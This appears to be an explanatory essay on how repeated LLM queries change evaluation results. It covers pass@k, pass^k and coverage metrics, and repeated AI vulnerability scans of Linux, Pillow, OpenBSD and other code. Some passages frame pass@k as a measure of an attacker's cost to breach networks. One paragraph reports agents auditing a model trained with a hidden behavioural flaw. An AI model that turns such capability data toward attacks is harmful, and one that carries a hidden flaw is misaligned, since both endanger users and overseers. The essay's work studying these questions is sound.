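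Much of a low score can come from unreliability. On TBLite, Tmax-9B failed 45 percent of its attempts. The 16 tasks it never solved account for 16 of those percentage points. The other 29 points, nearly two-thirds of its failures, came from tasks it solved at least once.

Although the gap shrank, the small model fell further behind in the ratio of unsolved tasks. Tmax-9B left 1.65 times as many tasks unsolved as GLM-5.2 after one attempt and twice as many after 32 attempts (16 against 8). GLM-5.2 also had less room to improve, with 27 points left to gain after one attempt, compared with 45 for Tmax-9B.

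The number of attempts also affected the ranking of the two small models. With one attempt, Tmax-9B led Qwen3.5-9B on TBLite by 55 percent to 42 percent. With 32 attempts, Qwen3.5-9B solved 85 tasks and Tmax-9B solved 84. On these tasks, the extra training seems to have made Tmax-9B more reliable without increasing the number of tasks it could solve. On the harder set, Tmax-9B still led after 32 attempts, by 61.8 percent to 56.2 percent.

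Even 32 attempts can't always settle whether a model can do a task. Qwen3.5-9B solved a task called mlflow-register once in 32 attempts and never solved one called token-auth-websocket. GLM-5.2 solved the first 29 times and the second 26 times. The difference between one success and none could easily be luck, because a model with a 1 in 32 chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail 32 times in a row 36 percent of the time.

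Asking a model how likely it is to succeed doesn't replace running it. Suvarna and colleagues asked models to estimate their chances in advance, and both Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 estimated an 88 percent chance of success on token-auth-websocket, the task that Qwen3.5-9B failed 32 times. All three models were overconfident on average. On TBLite, their estimates exceeded their true success rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B.

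### Does a deterministic answer hide more than a random one?

A greedy query can produce a rare success only if that success lies on the greedy path, and repeating the query hardly helps. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to argue against deterministic evaluation in general, partly in reply to Thinking Machines Lab's work on repeatable outputs.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and that one fixed answer per prompt summarizes it badly. A fixed answer can hide ability if the model usually gets a question right but greedy decoding leads to a mistake. It can also hide fragility if wrong or harmful answers are too rare to appear under greedy decoding. They accept that developers need deterministic output to find faults in software and for some kinds of training, but they oppose making it the norm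 for evaluation and everyday use. They argue that the frequency of each kind of answer is what should stay stable from one test to the next.

Suppose a model has to choose between two labels for a sentence. It picks the right one in 60 percent of sampled answers, but its greedy answer is always wrong, perhaps because the single most likely wording belongs to the wrong label. A majority vote over nine sampled answers would be right 73 percent of the time.

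Joshi and colleagues tested for this effect by asking open models to label sentiment or detect sarcasm in online reviews and comments written in three varieties of English. They compared greedy decoding with a majority vote over up to 64 random answers. For ten models shown individually, the largest gain from voting ranged from about 5 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Llama 3 70B gained only about 5 points on sentiment because its greedy answers were already mostly right. Voting helped most when a model's answers varied moderately. It made little difference when they nearly all agreed or were spread almost evenly among the labels.

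This supports the claim that a greedy answer can understate a model's ability, but the comparison changes the number of answers as well as the method, since the greedy method gets only one answer and the random method gets many. With Mistral-7B on the sentiment task, the gain falls towards zero when there are fewer than four answers to vote on. Most of the benefit may therefore come from voting, and a single random answer may be no better than a greedy one.

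Majority voting is also the wrong test for rare abilities. If a model picks the correct label out of two 30 percent of the time, a majority vote over nine answers is correct only 10 percent of the time, even though at least one of the nine is correct 96 percent of the time. Joshi and colleagues call their voting method "best-of-k", which readers could easily confuse with pass@k.

In a separate experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested whether 17 models stayed accurate when questions were reworded. They divided each model's accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 means that rewording did no harm. Across four tasks, GPT-4o's ratios were between 0.75 and 0.84 with greedy decoding and between 0.87 and 0.93 with a vote over ten random answers. Most other models also had higher ratios with voting, but there were exceptions, such as Vicuna-7B, whose ratio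 on one of the tasks was slightly higher with greedy decoding.

These results don't support the claim that greedy answers hide fragility, because here they made the model look less robust than it is. Voting also discards minority answers, where rare failures would appear. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare harmful outputs are better evidence that a small test can miss bad behaviour.

In a third test, the models summarised news articles while following instructions about length, content and style. For each article, Joshi and colleagues generated up to 32 summaries and kept the one with the best scores. The gain over greedy decoding rose quickly up to about eight summaries and then levelled off. The researchers used the same scores to choose the summary and to judge it, and one of those scores compared it with a summary written by a person, which an ordinary user would not have. The experiment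 therefore shows what the models can produce, which may be better than what a user would get.

The exact numbers in *Stochastic CHAOS* are also questionable. The caption of the graph showing how accuracy rises with more answers contains the word "placeholder". The text describes accuracy as still rising at 64 answers, but describes Mistral-7B's gain as collapsing above 32. The list of models includes a Llama 3 with 7 billion parameters, a size Meta never released. Greedy decoding plausibly hides some ability, given how sampling works, but these experiments are a weak basis for estimating how much.

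### When a success is only a guess

One success in many attempts is weak evidence of skill when a question has only a few possible answers. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) applies this objection to a debate about training. Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked. The trained model beats the original when each gets one attempt per problem, but the original often overtakes it when each gets a very large number of attempts. Some researchers have concluded from this that the training reduces the range of problems a model can solve.

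Dragoi and colleagues reply that many of the original model's extra successes could be luck. The answers in one set of probability problems take only 30 different values. A program that chose among those values at random would need 89 tries for a 95 percent chance of picking the right one. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 tries at each.

They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which the model's p is at least τ (tau), a threshold between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.2, for example, a task counts if the model solves it in at least a fifth of its queries. On a version of the probability test that differed from the training problems, the original model did best with a very large number of attempts, but its score dropped sharply when the threshold reached only 0.025, or one success in 40 queries.

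Cover@τ contains all the information in pass@k, because pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over every threshold:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

A task with success probability p counts towards Cover@τ at every threshold τ up to p. Adding up the weights that pass@k gives those thresholds yields 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k is 1, all thresholds have equal weight. When k is 10, thresholds below 0.2 have 89 percent of the weight, and when k is 100, thresholds below 0.03 have 95 percent. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success.

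The objection that a model may have succeeded by guessing is strong for multiple-choice questions and short numerical answers, but much weaker for long tasks. If each of the 32 steps in AISI's network attack offered only two choices, a model that chose at random would complete the attack about once in four billion attempts.

Software repairs are also hard to guess if the tests are good. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 105 software tasks with tests designed to reject partial fixes. Each test must reject the original faulty program and accept a known correct repair, and the developers also try it on repairs that look plausible but are wrong. In one task, clearing a date field should remove the saved date, but typing an invalid date should leave it unchanged, so the test must reject a repair that removes the date in both cases. A model that passes a test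 like this once in 32 attempts has probably produced a real repair, even though it can't do so reliably.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a success was a guess. An attacker who guesses a password on the 89th try still gets in.

### At least one success, or success every time

Pass@k can also mislead the people who use a model, because they usually get one answer and may not be able to pick the best of many. In Suvarna and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5-9B solved 85 percent of the TBLite tasks at least once in 32 attempts, but a randomly chosen attempt succeeded only 42 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 54 percent when the model chose among its own 32 attempts and to 65 percent when GLM-5.2 chose among them, 20 points short of what a perfect judge would achieve. Qwen3.5-9B solved the mlflow-register task in one of its 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successful.

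Someone who needs a model to work every time can use pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in *tau-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents. For a single task with success rate p, it equals p^k. If c of n queries succeed, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k queries that contain only successes. Like pass@k, it is a weighted average of Cover@τ, but its weights, kτ^(k−1), favour high thresholds. When k is 10, thresholds above 0.8 have 89 percent of the weight.

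The measures can give very different impressions of the same attempts, as AISI's results on The Last Ones show.

| Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | At least one of three succeeds (pass@3) | All three succeed (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, 3 of 10 | 30% | 71% | 1% |
| Newer version, 6 of 10 | 60% | 97% | 17% |

An average over many tasks isn't enough to work out pass^k. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, averaged over five runs. That figure could come from a model that always solves the same 73 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, or from one that solves each task 73 percent of the time.

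Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models that both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. Model A has a p of 0.5 on every task, while Model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Given three attempts, A solves 87.5 percent of the tasks at least once and B solves 50 percent. If all three attempts have to succeed, A solves only 12.5 percent and B still solves 50 percent. A has the higher pass@k for every k above 1, yet B has the higher Cover@τ at every threshold above 0.5. But if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is also at least as high for every k.

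Real models can swap ranks in the same way. Dragoi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several methods and tested them on integration problems. At τ = 0.2, the copy trained with GRPO solved 66 percent of the problems and the one trained with KL-Cov solved 62 percent. At τ = 0.8, KL-Cov solved 56 percent and GRPO solved 49 percent. This difference was hard to see in their pass@1 scores, which were 59.7 percent for GRPO and 58.6 percent for KL-Cov.

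Pass@k is usually the more useful measure of a dangerous ability, with k set to the number of attempts an attacker could afford. One success may be all the attacker needs, and it is often obvious when an attack has worked. If p is 30 percent, the first success takes 3.3 attempts on average. AISI estimates that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the cost of several attempts would deter few attackers.

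However, pass@k assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. AISI's version of The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a closely monitored network, a failed attack could alert the defenders, who might then block the attacker or fix the weakness, so pass@k would overstate the risk. Pass@k is more realistic for an attacker who can practise on a copy of the target, or who can attack many similar targets and needs to breach only one.

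A dependable assistant should have a high pass^k, or a high Cover@τ at a demanding threshold. If an assistant handles each request correctly 95 percent of the time, it has only a 36 percent chance of handling 20 requests correctly. It is almost certain to get at least one of the 20 right, but that doesn't help someone who needs all of them. Reliability matters even more for an agent that can delete files or spend money, because a later success may not undo the damage.

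Other uses fall between these two cases. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a coding agent four times and keep a version that passes, so pass@4 describes what the programmer will get. A programmer who has no tests, or other way to tell which version works, will get results closer to pass@1.

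## Do repeated queries find more real problems?

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes giving OpenAI's o3 model the same piece of Linux code 100 times and asking it to look for one general kind of memory error. He knew the code contained one, because he had found it by hand. The model found it in 8 runs. In 66 runs it concluded that there was no such error, and Heelan counted 28 false reports. (These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.)

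A single run of o3 would therefore have missed the flaw 92 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none, but even 100 runs each aren't enough to tell with much confidence which of those two models is better. If they were equally good and had three successes between them, one model would get all three about a quarter of the time.

Heelan then made the task harder by including more of the surrounding program, about 12,000 lines of code instead of 3,300. The model found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. This drop is probably real, because if the extra code made no difference, nine successes would split at least as unevenly as eight to one less than 4 percent of the time.

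But while reading the output of the longer runs, Heelan found a report of a second, similar flaw that he hadn't known about. It was real, and it now has a fix. The longer runs had produced the more valuable result even though they were worse at finding the known flaw, and a test that counted only that flaw would have scored them at 1 percent. Heelan also realised from the new report that his own proposed repair for the first flaw was incomplete. When he went back to the original 100 runs, he found that some of o3's suggested repairs had the same weakness and others avoided it.

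He estimated the ratio of useful to useless output in this search at about 1 to 50, so finding the new flaw took a lot of reading as well as 100 runs.

### Ten identical scans

Heelan's experiment followed one or two flaws. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, measured how a whole list of findings changes from run to run. Their team at IBM Research built BugStone-E2E, which turns records of past security flaws into rules for finding similar ones. Ordinary software first lists every place in a program that matches a rule and discards the plainly harmless ones. A language model then examines each remaining place, or candidate, and labels it buggy, a false positive or unknown.

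The team ran this system ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, with GPT-5 mini as the model. The first stage doesn't use a language model, so every run found the same 30,594 matches and reduced them to the same 8,115 candidates. Any difference between the ten lists of findings therefore came from the model's judgments.

Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 findings, where a finding is one location in the code. The totals were similar, but the scans often reported different locations. The union of findings, meaning everything that at least one scan reported, contained 243 locations. Only 56 of them appeared in all ten scans, and 55 in just one.

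If all 243 locations had been equally likely to appear in a scan, we would expect fewer than one to appear in all ten scans. The actual counts fit a mixture of three groups of locations, which the model reports almost always, about half the time and only rarely. The rarely reported locations are why extra scans keep adding findings, but ever more slowly.

| Number of scans | Distinct findings, on average | Share of the 243 found in ten scans | Share of the estimated 302 within reach |
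|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55% | 44% |
| 2 | 166 | 68% | 55% |
| 3 | 184 | 76% | 61% |
| 5 | 208 | 86% | 69% |
| 10 | 243 | 100% | 80% |

The figure of 302 is a Chao2 estimate of how many locations this system would report if it scanned Pillow indefinitely. The percentages in the third column, which readers are most likely to quote (75.8 percent for three scans and 85.7 percent for five), are shares of an incomplete list. Because 55 locations appeared in only one of the ten scans, an eleventh scan would probably have added five or six new ones.

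Nearly all the variation came from the model labelling the same location differently in different scans. Locations in the union were missing from individual scans 1,087 times, never because of a crash or a lost result. In 1,061 of these cases the model had examined the code and labelled it a false positive, and in the other 26 it gave no verdict.

The model gave 93 percent of the 8,115 candidates the same label every time, but its lists of findings were much less stable. Most candidates were easy, and the model dismissed about 97 percent of them in any one scan. Its labels could therefore match on nearly all candidates even if much of what it reported changed between scans.

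The changes also came in clusters. The system sent candidates to the model in 1,345 small batches, each containing places in one file that matched the same rule. The 509 candidates that switched between buggy and false positive came from only 153 of those batches, and labels within a batch tended to switch together. The model seems to have made something closer to one decision per batch than one per candidate, so ten doubtful candidates in a batch don't give ten separate chances of catching a problem. Wu and colleagues found essentially no correlation between batches.

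A single scan gave some indication of whether a finding would recur. Sometimes several rules pointed to the same location, so the model judged it more than once. Findings with more than one "buggy" judgment appeared in all ten scans 73 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for findings with only one.

### What the ten scans missed

Longer lists are useful only if they contain more real problems, and there is some direct evidence that they do. After the date of the version that Wu and colleagues scanned, Pillow's developers disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in it. A typical scan reported one of them, and the ten scans together reported four.

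Finding four vulnerabilities instead of one is a considerable improvement for someone trying to protect users of Pillow. The ten scans found about 80 percent of what the system could report, but they still missed 17 of the 21 vulnerabilities because most never reached the model.

| What happened to the 21 vulnerabilities | Number | Could more scans find them? |
|---|---|---|
| The system had no rule for this type of flaw | 8 | No |
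| The first stage did not list the location for other reasons | 6 | No |
| The filter discarded the location as harmless | 2 | No |
| The model examined the location but never reported it | 1 | Possibly |
| The model reported the location in at least one scan | 4 | Yes |

No number of scans could have found more than five of the 21 vulnerabilities, or 24 percent, because finding the other 16 required a new rule or a less aggressive filter. The model examined one of the five but never reported it. More scans might still find it, since ten failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 26 percent.

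We also don't know how many of the 243 locations contained real flaws. BugStone-E2E has a later stage that tries to trigger each reported problem in a running copy of the program, but the ten scans stopped before it. Of the 2,125 findings that this stage handled on 14 other projects, it produced evidence from a running program for 644, rejected 1,099 as harmless or not exploitable, and left 382 undecided. If Pillow was similar, a large share of the extra findings may be false alarms. The rare ones could be more or less likely to be real than the rest.

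The study also covers only one program and, for the most part, one model. When Wu and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex security scanner ten times on the same version of Pillow, the ten lists overlapped much less. Codex organises the work differently, so the coverage figures in the first table may not apply to other tools.

### Ten runs of a small model or one of a large one

Wu and colleagues also gave the same 8,115 candidates to six other models, once each. GPT-5.5 reported 127 locations and GPT-5.6 Sol reported 121, compared with GPT-5 mini's average of 134. One GPT-5 mini scan reported 78 percent of the locations that GPT-5.5 reported. Two GPT-5 mini scans overlapped by 79 percent, so switching to GPT-5.5 changed the list about as much as running GPT-5 mini again.

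Ten GPT-5 mini scans covered 97 to 99 percent of each stronger model's findings. No single model had more than four findings that the ten scans lacked.

A GPT-5 mini scan cost about $161, and the GPT-5.5 scan cost about $900. Wu and colleagues conclude that, for narrow judgments like these, several scans with a small model give more coverage than one scan with a frontier model at the same cost. Five GPT-5 mini scans would cost $805 and report about 208 locations, which gives their conclusion some support. However, the ten scans behind the 97 to 99 percent figure cost about $1,610, nearly twice as much as the GPT-5.5 scan.

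There are two other reasons for caution. First, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the stronger models that Wu and colleagues compared, cost only $71 per scan and reported 125 locations, so running it repeatedly may have been the best value, but nobody tried that. Second, a longer list is more likely to cover another model's findings, whether or not the extra entries are real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only 8 locations and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 36. They may have missed many real problems or reported fewer false ones, and without confirmed results it's impossible to tell which.

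The small model also had help that a general search wouldn't provide, because the rules had already picked out the suspicious places and described what would make each one dangerous. The model only had to judge them. In Heelan's test, o3 also had to find the place, and its success rate fell by seven-eighths when there was more code to search.

### Are the rarer findings real?

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), Galea Curmi and Wilde tested 24 combinations of a model and the software running it on a production program whose flaws were not public. Each combination scanned the program twice. A finding counted only if it passed a second check by the model itself, an independent review of the source code and an attempt to demonstrate the problem. This left 265 distinct security flaws.

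Galea Curmi and Wilde compared each model's two runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of findings in both runs divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 (no flaws in common) to 1 (exactly the same flaws). The models scored between 0.35 and 0.83. If the score is J, an average run contains (1 + J)/2 of all the flaws found across the two runs, which is 68 to 91 percent for these models. A second run therefore added between about 10 and 50 percent to the number of confirmed flaws.

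The model with the most findings, GLM-5.3, averaged 121 confirmed flaws per run and found 160 distinct flaws across its two runs. Of these, 82 appeared in both runs and 78 in only one, so nearly half were flaws that a single run could easily have missed. Putting these two counts into the Chao2 formula gives an estimate of about 179 flaws that the model could find. That is a lower bound, but it is well below the 265 that the 24 combinations found together, which suggests that rerunning one model can't replace using several.

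Findings that appear only once can be real, even when most findings appear only once. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, built a system of agents that looks for flaws in the code that checks a computer's software at startup. They scanned one such program, the runtime firmware of a security component called Caliptra, five times with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scans produced 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one scan and 3 appeared in all five.

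Maintainers of Caliptra judged all 24 findings from the first three scans without knowing which tool had produced them. They accepted 18, and MacDonald and colleagues ruled in favour of the other 6 after reviewers disagreed. The 24 findings covered 16 distinct issues, so at least 8 issues appeared in only one of the three scans, and all of them counted as real. The definition of a real problem was broad, though, and included missing safeguards that matter only against an attacker who has some further ability, such as physical access to the chip.

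Of the issues found in five scans, 16 were seen once and 5 were seen twice, which gives a Chao2 estimate of about 20 more still unseen. A sixth scan would probably have found about three of them. A scan cost about $180 and reported nine issues on average, or $20 per issue, whereas the sixth would have cost about $60 per new issue. That may still be cheap for code that the rest of the computer's security depends on, but the cost per new issue rises with every scan.

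### When a second run adds little

Repetition adds much less when the problems are familiar. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to review ten small JavaScript programs for security flaws. They ran each of five combinations of model and setting five times per program. As the reference, they used the findings of a conventional scanner sold by Snyk, which follows fixed rules and gives the same output every time.

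When a model matched a reference finding, it usually did so in every run. Across all settings, 134 of 158 matched findings appeared in all five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 each time, so the four later runs found no reference flaws that the first had missed. The models were much less consistent in what they reported beyond the reference list. Of 161 extra findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

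Snyk's data don't show that stable findings are true and unstable ones false. The reference list comes from a product that Snyk sells and isn't a complete list of the real flaws. In one program, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed and that the researchers think is probably real. In another, all 25 runs wrongly reported a similar flaw in code that only imitates a database and can't be attacked.

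In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues tested six models on four WordPress plugins (add-ons for websites), each with one vulnerability that the researchers had confirmed in advance. They used five different prompts for each plugin and ran each of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt three times per model.

The share of combinations that gave the same result in all three rounds ranged from 50 percent for the two Qwen models to 95 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Together with the success rates, these shares show how much more the models found in the extra rounds.

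| Model | Average success in one round | Success at least once in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 55–65% |

Gemini was the most consistent, partly because it missed the same flaws each time. Its three rounds together found no more flaws than its best single round. Qwen 3.5 found seven flaws in every round, a success rate of 35 percent, but the seven were not always the same, and half of its combinations gave mixed results. An evaluator who reruns a test and gets the same score therefore still doesn't know whether the model solved the same tasks.

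With three attempts, Claude found the vulnerability in three of the four plugins with every prompt, which is why it scored 75 percent. No model found the flaw in the fourth plugin. But two of the five prompts named the type of flaw to look for, so part of the test was easier than an open search.

### Models that report only a few of many flaws

A run can also miss problems because it ends too early. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a language model plant one, three, five or nine types of flaw in thousands of files of ordinary code. They then asked five older models to list every type present and measured recall, the share of real problems that a model reports.

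In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94 percent of the vulnerabilities when there was one per file, 62 percent with three, 54 percent with five and 46 percent, or about four, with nine. GPT-4o mini found fewer than three of the nine. The models missed vulnerabilities even though the instructions told them to identify all of them.

Pushkar and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to stop after finding a few issues. The pattern fits, but the way the flaws were planted could also explain it. Nine flaws are harder to plant in a file than one, and if the model that planted them sometimes failed, recall would fall as the number rose even if the tested models never stopped early. Results also differed in Python, where Llama's recall rose from 51 percent for one flaw to 59 percent for nine. Mistral Small's figures for C and Python are identical to the last digit, so at least one set is presumably an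 error.

If models do stop early, the value of another run depends on whether it reports the same flaws. Suppose a model reports four of nine flaws, chosen at random each time. Three runs would then find 83 percent of the flaws on average, and five would find 95 percent. But if the model always reports the four most obvious flaws, a hundred runs would find no more than the first. Pushkar and colleagues didn't repeat their queries, so their data can't distinguish between these cases.

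Snyk's experiment suggests that the second case occurs. The largest program it tested, a to-do list manager, handled uploaded files unsafely in several places. Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort was perfectly consistent on this program and missed every reference flaw of this kind in all five runs. Tal and colleagues say the model found some representative problems but didn't list the repeated ones. A conventional scanner doesn't have this weakness, because it checks every place that matches its rules.

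### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

One way to avoid finding the same obvious flaws again is to send each run to a different part of the program. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, did this on a large scale with OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They asked the model to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each file was to contain interesting bugs, then started agents on the highest-rated files and worked down the list.

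About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that would let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A fair price for the discovery includes the runs that found nothing. The search cost an average of a few hundred dollars per finding.

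These runs weren't identical repeats, so we can't use them to estimate the model's chance of finding the 27-year-old flaw. It might have found the flaw every time it looked at the right file, in which case most of the benefit of a thousand runs came from looking in more places. Or it might have found the flaw only once in fifty tries, in which case other flaws of the same kind probably remain in files the model has already read.

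Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, which existing tools can confirm by detecting when the program misuses its memory, so false alarms took little effort to rule out. Many other searches lack this advantage. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should behave, rarely cause such a visible failure. When no tool can confirm a finding, each extra run gives someone more reports to check by hand. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and reports that the simplest methods worked best.

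### Scientific papers and hidden flaws in models

Similar results appear outside software security. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find 91 errors in 83 published papers, each serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21 percent of the errors, and only about one in 16 of its reports was right. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same error twice. More runs would therefore have found more real errors, but also produced so many false reports that a reader might have done better to check the paper directly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the variation between runs is more informative than the scores.

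Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a case in which pooling results clearly helped. Researchers had trained a model to have a hidden behavioural flaw, and an agent had to identify it by questioning and testing the model. A single investigation succeeded 13 percent of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The researchers knew what the flaw was, so false alarms can't explain this improvement, though they might explain some of the extra findings on Pillow.

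### Which misses more runs can fix

Repeating a query helps when the model examines the right evidence but its judgment varies between runs. Examples include the four Pillow vulnerabilities that ten scans caught and the WordPress flaws that Qwen 3.5 found in only some rounds.

More runs seem unlikely to find the flaw in the fourth WordPress plugin, because the models kept making the same mistake. Six models tried five prompts three times each, and all 90 attempts failed. Each model made only 15 attempts, and 15 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 18 percent, so the count alone doesn't prove that the flaw was beyond them. But in their written reasoning, the models that reached the right code noted that it made users' input safe and concluded that no attack was possible. None recognised that a later step undid this protection. The flaw also matters only if the website's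 owner turns on an option that is off by default, and Neef and colleagues suggest that some models may have skipped the code for that reason.

The tool cannot find some other flaws because it never reads the code that contains them. Wu and colleagues also tested five set-ups on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. The developers had since disclosed 64 vulnerabilities in that version that could be traced to particular places in the code. All five set-ups missed the same 21. Four of these were in files that none of the tools could process. Another involved reusing a number that must be different for each encrypted message. No single line of code looks wrong in that case, so none of BugStone-E2E's rules could describe it.

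A system can also find a real flaw and then discard it. MacDonald and colleagues tested Mjolnir once on code with 34 known flaws, using Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents that read the code found 18, but the agents that reviewed the reports wrongly dismissed 8 of them, leaving 10. With the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the reading agents found 19 and the reviewers wrongly dismissed only 2. Another run might recover some of the dismissed flaws if the reviewers' decisions vary from run to run, but not if they consistently apply a mistaken idea of what matters. Giving the reviewers the same report several times would test this with less computation than rerunning the whole system.

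The same approach works for any flaw that the evaluator already knows about. If the model misses it in a scan of the whole program, the evaluator can show the model only the relevant code and ask again several times. Heelan's two experiments were in effect such a test, and o3's success rate rose from 1 percent of runs to 8 percent when it was given less code. A large increase like this means that the model can recognise the flaw but has trouble finding it in a large amount of code, so it should get smaller pieces. If the model still fails every time when shown only the relevant code, the evaluator should change the instructions or the model before paying for more runs.

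## How are real findings separated from false alarms?

When an evaluator pools the findings from many runs by taking their union, the list gains mistakes as well as real problems. The simplest methods for shortening it use only the number of runs that reported each finding. A majority vote keeps the findings that more than half of the runs reported, while the intersection keeps only those that every run reported.

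Suppose a model reports a certain real bug in 8 percent of its runs, and an evaluator makes 20 runs. The combined list of everything reported in any run will include the bug 81 percent of the time. A majority vote keeps the bug only if at least 11 runs report it, which would happen in about one in 14 million sets of 20 runs.

The program might also contain 200 harmless places that look slightly suspicious, each of which the model wrongly reports in 1 percent of runs. A single run produces two false alarms on average, and 20 runs combined produce about 36 different ones. Finally, suppose the model misunderstands one piece of harmless code in 90 percent of runs.

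| Rule for 20 runs | Chance of keeping the real bug | False alarms kept from the 200 harmless places | Chance of keeping the persistent mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 run (union) | 81% | 36 | over 99.9% |
| At least 2 runs | 48% | 3 | over 99.9% |
| At least 11 runs (majority) | almost zero | almost none | over 99.9% |
| All 20 runs (intersection) | almost zero | almost none | 12% |

Requiring two reports removes about nine-tenths of the scattered false alarms, but it also often loses the real bug. A majority vote loses the bug and keeps the persistent mistake. No threshold can remove the mistake and keep the bug, because the model reports the mistake more often.

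Voting has the same weakness on mathematics problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a majority vote over answers from Llama 3 8B was right on about 43 percent of a set of competition problems, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, reached 98 percent. A wrong answer therefore outvoted the right one on more than half of the problems. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a strong verifier can pick out correct but rare answers that a vote might miss.

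### The reading load

Someone reading the union of the reports from Heelan's 100 runs on Linux code would have found 8 correct reports and 28 false alarms, or 3.5 false alarms for each correct report. All 8 correct reports described the same flaw, so removing duplicates would leave one real flaw and up to 28 false ones, depending on how many of the false alarms repeated each other.

The false alarms appeared even though Heelan had told the model to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. He hadn't tested whether that instruction helped, and he compared using it to saying a prayer.

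Later runs make the reader check more false alarms for each expected discovery. At these rates, the first run adds an average of 0.28 false alarms and has an 8 percent chance of finding the flaw, or 3.5 false alarms per expected discovery. If false alarms rarely repeat, the twentieth run adds about as many, but it finds something new only if the first 19 runs all missed the flaw. The ratio therefore rises to 17 false alarms per expected discovery for the twentieth run and about 200 for the fiftieth.

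The longer search produced about 50 useless reports for each useful one, so spending 20 minutes on each report would take about 17 hours per discovery. A reader may also stop paying attention. Heelan wasn't sure he would have read every report carefully enough to notice the better repairs that some contained.

### Are recurring findings more likely to be true?

If real findings recur and false ones don't, a reader can start with the reports that came up most often. In Snyk's study of Claude models, 86 percent of the findings that appeared in all five repeats were on the study's reference list, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

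This probably exaggerates how well recurrence predicts whether a finding is real. A match means only that the model agreed with Snyk's own scanner. The counting rules also favoured matched findings. Tal and colleagues accepted a match if the model named the right type of flaw, even if it gave the wrong file or line. They treated two unmatched reports as the same finding only if the type, file and line all agreed. A model that described one problem five times with slightly different line numbers would therefore look consistent if the scanner had also reported the problem, and inconsistent if it hadn't.

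The number of one-off reports also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five unmatched findings, each of which appeared in at least two repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared once. But Sonnet also found 81 percent of the flaws on the reference list in an average run, compared with 68 percent for Opus, so choosing Opus to reduce unmatched findings would have meant missing more of the listed flaws.

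All 25 runs reported two database flaws, one false and one probably real, so recurrence alone does not show that a finding is real. Both concern SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that the program passes to its database as part of a command. In the false case, the models flagged a function called dbQuery, which receives a command containing a name the user typed but only prints the command and returns an empty list. In the probably real case, a to-do list manager builds a deletion command by attaching an item's number to the end.

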